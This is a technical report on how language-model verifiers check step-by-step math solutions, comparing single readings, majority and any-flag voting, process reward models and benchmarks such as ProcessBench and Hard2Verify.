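# Checking mathematical reasoning over several rounds: how LLM verifiers that revisit their own verdicts compare with single checks and debate

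## The checking task and how success is scored

A large language model (LLM) given a math problem usually writes a solution in short steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and ends with an answer. Checking the solution means deciding whether every step is correct. Mathematicians can do this, but slowly, so developers now use other LLMs for much of the checking. A model that checks solutions is called a verifier, and its judgement is called a verdict. Developers use verdicts to pick the best of several solutions, to reward a model during training, or to send a flawed proof back for another attempt.

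One verifier can read the solution once. Several can read it independently and vote, or they can debate, reading one another's reasons before they answer again. *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each verifier recheck its own earlier verdict, round after round, until the verdicts settle. Comparing these procedures requires using the same task and the same scoring method for each.

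### From a worked solution to a verdict

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *ProcessBench*, their collection of solutions with marked errors. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered in five steps, which the collection numbers from 0:

- Step 0: the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
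- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: the cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: therefore n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, so a verifier should return the number 2. The correct answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

Checking the final answer can show that a solution is wrong, but it doesn't locate the error, and it misses faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid rule, and language models make similar mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had experts read the steps of solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems, 18.8% on high-school competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came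 from open models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact shares may not hold for newer systems, but among these solutions a correct answer was weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Many olympiad problems also ask for a proof, which has no short final answer to check.

In the standard task, the verifier receives a problem P and a solution S = {s0, s1, …, s(n−1)} and outputs one index i from {−1, 0, …, n−1}. An output of −1 means that every step is correct. Any other value means that step s(i) is the first wrong one. In *ProcessBench*, experts counted a step as wrong if it contained an arithmetic error, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification.

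Only the first error counts, because labellers could reasonably disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. Step 3 above, for example, is a true statement, but it continues a line of reasoning that has already gone wrong. Ignoring the later steps also loses little. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when there is no easy answer to compare against, judging a solution amounts to looking for its first mistake.

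Some tests score only the verifier's decision to accept or reject the whole solution, regardless of where it locates any error.

### Rates, and the score that combines them

A verifier can go wrong by missing errors or by inventing them, so one percentage won't describe it. Three rates do most of the work:

- The **detection rate** is the share of faulty solutions that the verifier rejects, whichever step it blames.
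- The **exact-location rate** is the share of faulty solutions for which it names the right first wrong step.
- The **acceptance rate** is the share of correct solutions that it passes. One minus this is the false-rejection rate.

The exact-location rate can't exceed the detection rate, since naming the right step already means rejecting the solution, but it can be much lower. On *Hard2Verify*, a test built on olympiad proofs (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 93.67% of faulty solutions but named the first wrong step in only 62.66%. Part of this gap arises because the detection prompt asked for a judgement on every step, while the location prompt asked directly for the first error. When the researchers instead took the first error from the step-by-step judgements, their published averages imply an exact-location rate of about 67.7%, still 26 points below the detection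 rate. A reader who sees "the verifier caught 90% of errors" therefore needs to know which rate was measured.

The usual summary is the balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and either the detection rate or the exact-location rate, here D:

balanced F1 = 2 × A × D / (A + D)

The balanced F1 is close to the ordinary average of the two rates when they are similar, and far below it when one is very low. Two results from Guo and colleagues show this on grade-school problems where the verifier had to name the wrong step. GPT-4o mini, reading each solution once, located 75.0% of the errors and passed 82.9% of the correct solutions. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 75.0 × 82.9 / 157.9 = 78.8, close to the ordinary average. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, located 64.7% of the errors when the researchers took the most frequent of five verdicts, but it passed only 3.1% of the correct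 solutions, or 6 out of 193. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 64.7 × 3.1 / 67.8 = 5.9, while the ordinary average would be 33.9.

So a verifier that accepts or rejects almost everything gets a balanced F1 near zero. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct accepted almost everything on the olympiad proofs of Pandit and colleagues, with an acceptance rate of 97.62%, an exact-location rate of 1.27% and a balanced F1 of 2.50.

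Balanced F1 does not account for how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty, and a verifier detects 75% of the faulty ones and accepts 82.9% of the rest. Its balanced F1 is 78.8, but it rejects 75 faulty solutions and about 154 correct ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are wrong.

Pandit and colleagues define a random guesser as one that gets 50% on both rates, for a score of 50. That baseline is fair for accept-or-reject judgments but far too high for locating the exact error. Their solutions average 9.3 steps, so a verifier that accepts half of all solutions at random and picks a random step as the error in the rest would find the right step in about 5% of faulty solutions and score around 10. Some of the models they describe as worse than guessing at finding the first error score well above 10.

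Pandit and colleagues, and Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call a correct solution the "positive" case. In their papers, the detection rate is therefore the true negative rate, the acceptance rate is the true positive rate, and a "false negative" is a sound proof that the verifier rejected. Papers that treat the error as the thing to be found may reverse these terms, as in medicine, where a positive test finds something wrong. The meaning of "F1" also varies. In most of machine learning it combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are justified, but Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use "F1" for what this report calls balanced F1.

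### Verifiers that score and verifiers that reason in words

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. In the version that Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI, the model reads the solution once and predicts one token at the end of every step. The probability of the token for "correct" is that step's score. Multiplying the scores gives an estimate of the probability that the whole solution is right, while *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) takes the lowest step score instead. The choice matters for long solutions, where multiplication can give a low result even if no single step looks suspicious. Ten steps at 0.95 each come to 0.60 by multiplication and 0.95 by the lowest-score rule. The verdict is the first step whose score falls below a chosen threshold, or −1 if none does.

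Good training labels are hard to get. Human labels are expensive, and *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that the best-known set, OpenAI's PRM800K, has 800,000 of them but covers just 12,000 problems. A cheaper method, known from the Math-Shepherd model, grades a step by estimating how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. This method can give a false step a good grade, because solutions that continue from a false step can still reach the right answer.

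The alternative is to give an ordinary language model the problem and the numbered steps, ask it to criticise the steps one at a time, and have it finish with an index. Zheng and colleagues wrote the prompt that Guo and colleagues later reused for their first round. This kind of verifier produces a written argument and needs no special training, although developers can train one.

On *ProcessBench*, strong verifiers that reason in words scored higher than PRMs. Five existing PRMs had average balanced F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1, and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5. Among the prompted models, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 5.1. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompted open models each got eight attempts and a vote, though o1-mini had only one attempt. The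 researchers suggest that writing before judging lets a model think longer about each step.

Later PRMs narrowed that gap but did not close it on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 at finding the first error on the olympiad proofs of Pandit and colleagues, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. The two designs have also become less distinct, as some PRMs now write out long reasoning before they score. *ScalePRM* cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which such PRMs matched or beat score-only models that had many more training labels. Debate and repeated self-checking need written reasons, because a score alone leaves nothing to dispute or reread.

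### The test sets

Much of the evidence on how well verifiers perform comes from five test sets. Three of them, *ProcessBench*, PRM800K and *Hard2Verify*, appeared earlier in this report. MathCheck* (the asterisk is part of the name) is a mixture Guo and colleagues assembled, partly from material in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced IMO-GradingBench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*.

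| Test set | Size | Level | Source of the labels | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | Grade school to olympiad | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics | First wrong step |
| PRM800K | 75,000 solutions, 800,000 step labels | High-school competition | Human labellers working for OpenAI | Steps, up to the first wrong one |
| MathCheck* | 516 faulty and 193 correct solutions | Grade school | Errors planted by GPT-4-Turbo, checked by graduate students; correct solutions from ProcessBench | First wrong step |
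| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions, 1,860 labelled steps | Recent olympiads, mostly proofs | 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees | Every step, first wrong step, whole solution |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 proofs | International Mathematical Olympiad | Human expert graders | Whole solution, 0 to 7 points |

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues used solutions written by twelve open models: 400 to problems from GSM8K (grade school) and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts labelled each solution with the help of a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts labelled it until three labels matched. The researchers dropped solutions that never got three matching labels, and the whole process discarded about 30%. The discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so the test may be somewhat easier than the material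 it came from. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts still agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. The overall score is the simple average of the scores on the four sources, so the 400 easy solutions count as much as each set of 1,000.

Experts have struggled with this in other projects too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, graders who independently marked the same work agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect.

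PRM800K was originally training data. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. All the solutions came from one model derived from GPT-4. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that only about 5% of them were chosen at random, so they are not a representative sample of that model's work. For the other 95%, the team picked solutions with wrong answers that its current process reward model rated highly, because these were convincing. Guo and colleagues test on 300 randomly chosen problems and count neutral steps as correct. Their reported rates are consistent with 73 correct solutions and 227 faulty ones, so the verdict on a single correct solution changes the acceptance rate by 1.4 points.

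MathCheck* combines solutions from two sources. Zhou and colleagues started from 129 GSM8K problems, produced three variants of each, and asked GPT-4-Turbo to take a correct solution and introduce a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. This gave 516 faulty solutions and no correct ones, so Guo and colleagues added the 193 correct GSM8K solutions from *ProcessBench*. Because the faulty and correct solutions have different authors, a verifier might pick up on style as well as mathematics. The acceptance rates on MathCheck* and on the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench* are also the same measurement, since both are computed on those 193 solutions.

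*Hard2Verify* is closer to the work that verifiers now face. Three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) answered 80 olympiad problems from 2024 and 2025, and annotators spent more than 500 hours on one round of labelling and three of review. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound, or if it used a theorem whose conditions did not hold. The rule about inherited mistakes affects the scores for individual steps but not the position of the first error. The rates for the prompted verifiers imply that only 42 of 200 solutions are fully correct, so the acceptance rates are coarse here too.

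IMO-GradingBench has no step labels. Luong and colleagues ask a model to sort each proof into one of four grades, with roughly equal numbers of proofs in each, without a reference solution. The best model they tried in 2025, OpenAI's o3, matched the human grade 54.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues turn the same material into an accept-or-reject test in which only proofs with the full 7 points count as correct. A proof that earned 6 points because of a minor slip therefore counts as faulty, and accepting it lowers a verifier's detection rate. They also found serious errors in some proofs that had received full marks.

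## One pass by one verifier, and why it is unreliable

The simplest way to check a solution is to have one model read it once and return one verdict. Votes, debates and repeated rounds all start from such readings, and they can correct a wrong verdict only if another reading would change it.

### What happens in a single pass

For a single pass, the model gets the *ProcessBench* prompt by Zheng and colleagues, which asks it to critique each step and then give an index. The model puts the index in a box, as models usually do with the final answer to a math problem, so a program can extract it without parsing the critique.

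Some models break lines after every equation and others hardly at all. To prepare the numbered steps, the researchers therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redivide each solution into paragraphs that each held a complete step.

QwQ-32B-Preview's review of the cos 568° solution from the previous section shows how a pass can go well. The model approved step 0, then redid the subtraction in step 1 and approved that too. At step 2, it listed several identities that didn't settle whether cos θ = cos(180° − θ), then tested the claim with θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2, but the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the claim is false, and the model boxed 2 as the step with the error.

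The test with a number made the difference, and a review can have the same form without one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such reviews among the failures of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The model repeated the faulty line without recalculating it and approved the step.

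### Three ways to be wrong

A verifier can pass a faulty solution, reject a correct one, or reject a faulty one but place the error in the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues call a missed error "under-critical" and a false rejection "over-critical".

The mix of failures depends on the verifier. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on *Hard2Verify*, 23 of them prompted language models and six process reward models. In one version of the test, the verifier labelled every step right or wrong. If its first "wrong" label counts as its verdict, the published rates convert into these counts for the 158 faulty and 42 correct solutions:

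| Verifier | Faulty, passed | Faulty, wrong step blamed | Faulty, right step named | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 41 | 107 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 62 | 81 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32 | 45 | 81 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 55 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 126 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 20 | 6 | 1 |

GPT-5 flagged the wrong step four times as often as it missed an error altogether, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B mostly missed errors. GPT-5's wrong locations are tolerable if the reader only has to decide whether to send a proof back, but a reader who tries to repair the proof at the named step will often work on the wrong passage.

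One reason verifiers blame the wrong step is that a mistake may look harmless until its consequences appear. Suppose a class has 27 pupils and twice as many girls as boys. A solver misreads this as two more girls than boys, writes x + (x + 2) = 27, and gets 12.5 boys. The fractional answer is easy to notice, so a verifier may blame the last step, although the mistake was made in the first.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. They test whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step can support the next one. A verifier that reads only forwards applies just the first test, so it doesn't flag a step that passes that test but can't support its successor. It follows from the definitions that adding the second test can make the first flag come earlier but never later. Even an earlier flag may not mark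 where the error began. Their method, PRO, splits doubtful stretches into smaller steps and lists at most five suspects. It then rewrites each suspect to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and has the model choose among them.

On the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, PRO gained little over a method that checks blocks of steps forwards. With Qwen2.5-32B, both methods had an exact-location rate of 68.1%. PRO's rate was one to two points higher with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B it was 76.8%, compared with 71.0% for the forward method, but PRO's acceptance rate was lower, at 90.7% compared with 97.4%. These solutions average about five steps, so an error has few later steps to affect.

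The researchers also used an artificial task, adding up triangles of numbers, in which they could lengthen the chain of reasoning. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored slightly below the forward method at the smallest size (98.4 against 99.4) and about ten points above it at the largest (56.5 against 46.6). That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a higher score alone can't show that the forward method's wrong guesses came too late rather than too early.

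### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

Pandit and colleagues ranked prompted verifiers from strongest to weakest. Down the ranking, the share of wrong steps flagged fell towards 0, while the share of right steps accepted rose slightly towards 1. GPT-5 flagged 78.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 94.4% of the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43.7% and accepted 97.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 10.1% and accepted 98.4%. These verifiers differ almost entirely in how many errors they find. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and the researchers suggest that a verifier may need some of that ability to check such work at all.

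Easier tests can hide the weakness. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5 on *Hard2Verify* when asked for the first error, but had a balanced F1 of 58.0 on *ProcessBench*. When Zhou and colleagues ran the model on *ProcessBench* again, its exact-location rate fell from 68.6% on grade-school problems to 46.0% on high-school competition problems, and to 32.8% and 29.0% on the two olympiad collections. Its acceptance rate never fell below 88%. An average over all four sources therefore poorly predicts how the model will do on a hard proof.

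The errors that verifiers miss are often gaps in an argument. Pandit and colleagues looked at solutions that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, had reviewed. It had approved a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity after showing it at only a single point, and another where Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and left one out. Neither step contains a false calculation, so a verifier that only redoes the arithmetic would miss both errors.

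These verifiers date from 2025 or earlier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) provides some evidence on newer ones. Five models graded proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with 6 or 7 points counted as a pass. Every model also received a reference solution, which makes grading easier than in the standard task. On a sample of 200 proofs, the published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53 of the 57 proofs that human graders had passed and rejected 118 of the other 143. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, passed 51 and rejected 117. Even with a correct solution to compare against, both models passed about 17% to 18% of the proofs that the humans had failed. Some of those proofs had earned partial credit, so not all of these errors were gross oversights.

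Leniency also varied among the cheaper models. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Gemma-4-31B had an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of about 72%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an acceptance rate of 81% and a detection rate of about 90%. The models Grayzel tested returned a grade but no step number, so his test can't show whether newer models are better at locating errors.

### Asking for the first error, or for a label on every step

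The wording of the request also affects the result. Pandit and colleagues tested the prompted models in two ways, asking them either to find the first error directly or to label the steps. With step labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for locating the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, and gpt-oss-20B's rose from 45.3 to 57.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Of the 23 prompted models, 12 improved and 11 got worse.

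The researchers suggest that labelling every step forces closer inspection, which helps strong models find errors but overtaxes weak ones. The separate rates for correct and incorrect solutions don't support this very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro located about half the errors under either prompt (52.5% and 51.3%). Its whole gain came from accepting more correct solutions, 34 out of 42 instead of 22. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted more correct solutions, 41 instead of 37, but the share of errors it located exactly fell from 30.4% to 20.3%. The acceptance rate rose for 19 of the 23 models.

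A simpler explanation may be that asking for the first incorrect step hints that there is one, so some models keep looking until they have something to report. Step labels would remove the hint, which helps a model that was inventing errors but hurts one that was already too lenient. GPT-5 is a partial exception because, with step labels, it both located more errors and passed more correct solutions. The researchers advise trying both prompts on the verifier in question, and the even split among the 23 models supports this advice.

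### Longer reasoning inside one pass

A verifier can also reason for longer during its single pass. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and they generally write more before answering at higher settings. Pandit and colleagues scored the models' labels for individual steps at each setting. From low to high, the balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by about nine points, a relative gain of 12.3%.

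The researchers call this "sequential" scaling, but it differs from successive rounds of checking. In their test, the verifier writes one longer chain of reasoning and returns one verdict. It may return to earlier steps along the way, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with the cosine identity, but it is not given its finished verdict to review. The test therefore gives no direct evidence for or against successive self-checking.

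A single pass does provide a standard of comparison, because the tokens used for extra rounds could go to a longer first reading instead. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings by gpt-oss-20B brought almost no gain. More effort doesn't help every model. Grayzel found a large effect for gpt-oss-120B, but Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human graders on 84.0% of proofs at both its default and its high setting, and the high setting cost four times as much.

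### Models that check their own work

Developers often use the same model to solve a problem and to check the solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, from grade-school mathematics and Sudoku to general knowledge. The verifier received the problem and the solver's answer, wrote out its reasoning, and accepted or rejected the answer.

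Their main measure is verifier gain. Imagine drawing new solutions from the solver until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the share of accepted solutions that are correct equals the verifier's precision, so

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/66, or about 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If it accepted 80% of the wrong answers, its precision would be 54/86, or about 63%, a gain of only 3 points.

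Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked other models of its family, and largest across families. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The researchers measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into vectors and comparing their directions. Among 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers tended to accept more wrong answers and produce smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more similar.

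Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. For the strongest models, they also suggest that a model that checks its work while solving may already have removed the errors it can detect, leaving mostly errors it can't detect for the separate check. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found rechecking in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Consistent with this explanation, training Qwen models to reason made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but improved their checks of solutions from other model families.

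This evidence has two limits when applied to proof checking. The tests compare final answers, so a correct answer reached by an invalid argument counts as correct. They also included no model larger than 72 billion parameters.

Pandit and colleagues looked at the same question with larger models and step labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. Gemini may favour its own work, but its errors may also be harder to spot, since GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's solutions too.

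The researchers also found that models usually labelled a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this result is easy to achieve. A verifier that approved every step would label as many steps correctly as it had solved correctly, so to score higher it only has to catch more wrong steps than it falsely rejects.

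### Reading strictness from a model's internal states

Some missed errors seem to come from an inclination to approve rather than from a lack of skill. Zhou and colleagues looked for that inclination in a verifier's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. A verifier's written review usually has one paragraph per solution step, separated by blank lines. They hypothesized that the hidden state at the blank line encodes whether the model will approve the next step before the model writes anything about that step.

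They took 500 faulty solutions and had the same verifier read each one 16 times. They kept those that it had passed in at least one reading and located correctly in at least one other. Then they averaged the hidden states that came just before correct rejections, and subtracted the average of those that came just before false acceptances. The difference, d, is a direction that should make the verifier stricter. To apply it, they changed the hidden state h at each blank line to

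h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

where α sets the strength of the push and the rescaling keeps the length of h unchanged. A set of 500 correct solutions gave them a corresponding direction towards leniency.

With Qwen3-8B on the high-school competition problems, the strict direction removed up to 33.3% of the missed errors, and the lenient one removed up to 56.5% of the false rejections. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36. The push changed the reasoning as well as the verdict. In the example with x + 44, the model now calculated x + 59, so it had already been able to do the sum before the push.

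Pushing every review towards strictness catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore adds a small network that estimates from the hidden states whether the solution is correct, then uses that estimate to choose which way to steer. It raised Qwen3-8B's balanced F1 on *ProcessBench* from 69.9 to 72.3. On *Hard2Verify*, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained for evaluation rose from 41.5 to 51.1, getting better both at accepting correct work and at locating errors exactly. Even in thinking mode, Qwen3-8B located only 21.5% of the errors there after steering, up from 18.0%. Inclination explains part of the problem on hard proofs, but evidently not most of it. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

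### Mistakes that vary from run to run, and mistakes that recur

The selection step in that experiment depended on the fact that the same verifier can pass a solution in one reading and find its error in the next. Models usually generate text partly at random, and a different opening can lead to a different verdict. Grayzel ran his cheaper models four times on the same 200 proofs, and gpt-oss-120B's agreement with the human graders ranged from about 83% to 88%. Some of that variation may have come from the hosting, since his requests went to a changing pool of outside companies.

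An overall detection rate doesn't show how much verdicts on the same solution vary between readings. Let p be the probability that one reading detects the error in a given faulty solution. The expected detection rate of a single pass is the average of p over all faulty solutions. A rate of 50% could mean that p is 0.5 for every solution, or that p is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. A second independent reading would raise the expected share of errors detected at least once to 75% in the first case, but leave it at 50% in the second, because the verifier always misses the same errors. One run over a test set isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

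*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the statistical concepts of variance and bias to verifiers that give numerical scores. Averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K but does not change the bias. In the paper's test, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Each further evaluation added less, because the evaluations tended to be wrong in the same way on harder cases.

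On *Hard2Verify*, missed errors recurred across readings much more than false rejections did. Zhou and colleagues compared single readings by Qwen3-8B with the most frequent of eight verdicts from the same model. Voting raised the acceptance rate from 78.6% to 92.1%, so many of the false rejections had been chance results of a single reading. The exact-location rate rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. The model may still be able to catch some of the errors it missed, because an error caught in three readings out of ten would usually be outvoted.

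## Several independent checks and how to combine them

Rejecting a solution after a single objection can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. Given the same checks, the choice between these two rules determines how many errors the verifier lets through and how many correct solutions it rejects.

### Three rules and their error rates

Suppose a verifier reads a solution n times, each time from scratch and without seeing its earlier verdicts. If the solution is faulty, each reading rejects it with probability d. If the solution is correct, each reading rejects it with probability f, the false-alarm probability. The common rules all count rejections and differ in how many they require:

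- A **majority vote** rejects the solution if more than half of the readings do.
- The **any-flag rule** rejects it if at least one reading does. Huang and colleagues call this simple pessimistic verification.
- A **tunable threshold** lets the user choose the required number, t. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, call the extreme case t = n, in which every reading has to reject, optimistic voting.

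If the readings are independent, the number of rejections follows the binomial distribution. The chance of rejecting a faulty solution is then

detection rate = Σ C(n, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(n − k), summed from k = t to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of n. Putting f in place of d gives the false-rejection rate. For the any-flag rule it is easier to start from the chance that no reading objects, which makes the two rates 1 − (1 − d)^n and 1 − (1 − f)^n.

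Take a verifier that catches 40% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, and let it read each solution five times. A majority needs three, four or five rejections:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

The vote catches 32% of faulty solutions, fewer than the 40% a single reading catches. The same sum with 0.05 shows that it wrongly rejects about 0.1% of correct solutions. The any-flag rule catches 92% of faulty solutions (1 − 0.6⁵) and wrongly rejects 23% of correct ones (1 − 0.95⁵).

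| Rule | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40% | 5% | 56 |
| Any-flag (1 of 5) | 92% | 23% | 84 |
| 2 of 5 | 66% | 2.3% | 79 |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 32% | 0.1% | 48 |
| All must reject (5 of 5) | 1% | below 0.001% | 2 |

Requiring two rejections produces fewer false rejections and fewer missed errors than a single reading. The majority vote has a very low false-rejection rate, lower than most users would need, but it misses more errors.

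As n grows, the majority vote's detection rate falls towards zero if d is below one half and rises towards 100% if d is above one half. Under the any-flag rule, the detection rate and the share of correct solutions rejected both rise towards 100%, so after 20 readings the verifier in the example would reject 64% of correct solutions. The any-flag rule therefore depends heavily on a small f. With f at 1% instead of 5%, five readings would reject only 4.9% of correct solutions.

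The any-flag rule can also save some work, because a verifier that does its readings one at a time can stop at the first objection. In the example, it would need an average of 2.3 readings for a faulty solution and 4.5 for a correct one.

### When the same errors keep slipping through

These formulas assume that all faulty solutions are equally hard to check. Suppose instead that the verifier catches half of them 80% of the time and never catches the other half. One reading still catches 40% overall. With five readings, the any-flag rule catches nearly all of the detectable half, or about 50% of the total, while the majority vote catches 94% of that half, or 47% of the total. More readings can't take either rule past 50%, and the gap between the rules shrinks from 60 percentage points in the first example to three.

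This happens even though each reading starts afresh and the verdicts on any particular solution are independent. A miss is evidence that the solution belongs to the half whose errors the verifier can't see, so after one miss, the chance that the next reading also misses rises from 60% to 87%.

Let p again be the probability that one reading rejects a given solution. As the number of readings grows, the share that reject the solution approaches p. A majority vote then catches exactly the faulty solutions with p above one half, and the any-flag rule catches all those with p above zero, so the gains from voting eventually level off.

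Likewise, if false alarms fall on the same few correct solutions each time, the any-flag rule wrongly rejects far fewer solutions than 1 − (1 − f)^n predicts.

### The conflicting results

Four tests of repeated readings seem to disagree about whether combining them helps:

| Source | What each vote decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Each step | Majority of 4 to 16 readings: almost no change in balanced F1 |
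| Huang and colleagues | Whole proof | Majority: almost no change. Any-flag, 12 readings: balanced F1 from 78 to 87 |
| Nie and colleagues | Whole solution | Best threshold, 16 readings: detection on *Hard2Verify* from 54% to 69%. Little or no gain from 64 readings on two other sets |
| *ScalePRM* | Each step | Majority of 16 readings: agreement with human labels from 76% to 89% |

Pandit and colleagues tested whether many quick readings could replace one slow one. They had gpt-oss-20B read each *Hard2Verify* solution 32 times at its low reasoning setting, drew between 4 and 16 of those readings at random, and took the most frequent label for each step. They repeated the draw ten times for each sample size. The balanced F1 stayed close to the 59.7 of a single quick reading, well short of the score at the high setting. The researchers suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, in which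 thinking longer about each step helps more than making several rushed judgements.

A simpler possibility is that gpt-oss-20B flagged too few wrong steps at the low setting for a majority vote to help much, however well or badly the task suits parallel reading. At the high setting, the published scores imply that it flagged 57% of the wrong steps and accepted 93% of the right ones. If it accepted a similar share of the right steps at the low setting, its score there implies that it flagged only about 44% of the wrong ones on average, and a majority vote flags a step only when more than half of the readings do. The researchers didn't try the any-flag rule or a lower threshold on these readings, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

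Huang and colleagues made that comparison on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Majority voting barely changed the score, while the any-flag rule kept improving it as readings were added. With 12 readings, the any-flag rule raised balanced F1 from 78 to 87 for GPT-5 mini and from 52 to 77 for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The price rose about twelvefold, from 0.6 to 7.1 cents per proof for GPT-5 mini.

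Their explanation is that a single reading is unlikely to find an error but repeated readings raise the chance, while false alarms are rare because models usually reason soundly before they name an error. Their prompt probably helps too. They instruct the verifier to pass proofs with only minor, easily fixable slips, and to describe the most harmful error whenever it rejects a proof. Both instructions should lower f.

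Even so, f was too high for the simple formula to explain this result. GPT-5 mini passed 92.3% of the correct proofs in a single reading. If its false alarms had been independent from one reading to the next, only 0.923¹², or 38%, of the correct proofs would have survived 12 readings, and the balanced F1 could not have exceeded 55. A score of 87 requires at least about 76% to survive, so the false alarms must have fallen mostly on the same proofs.

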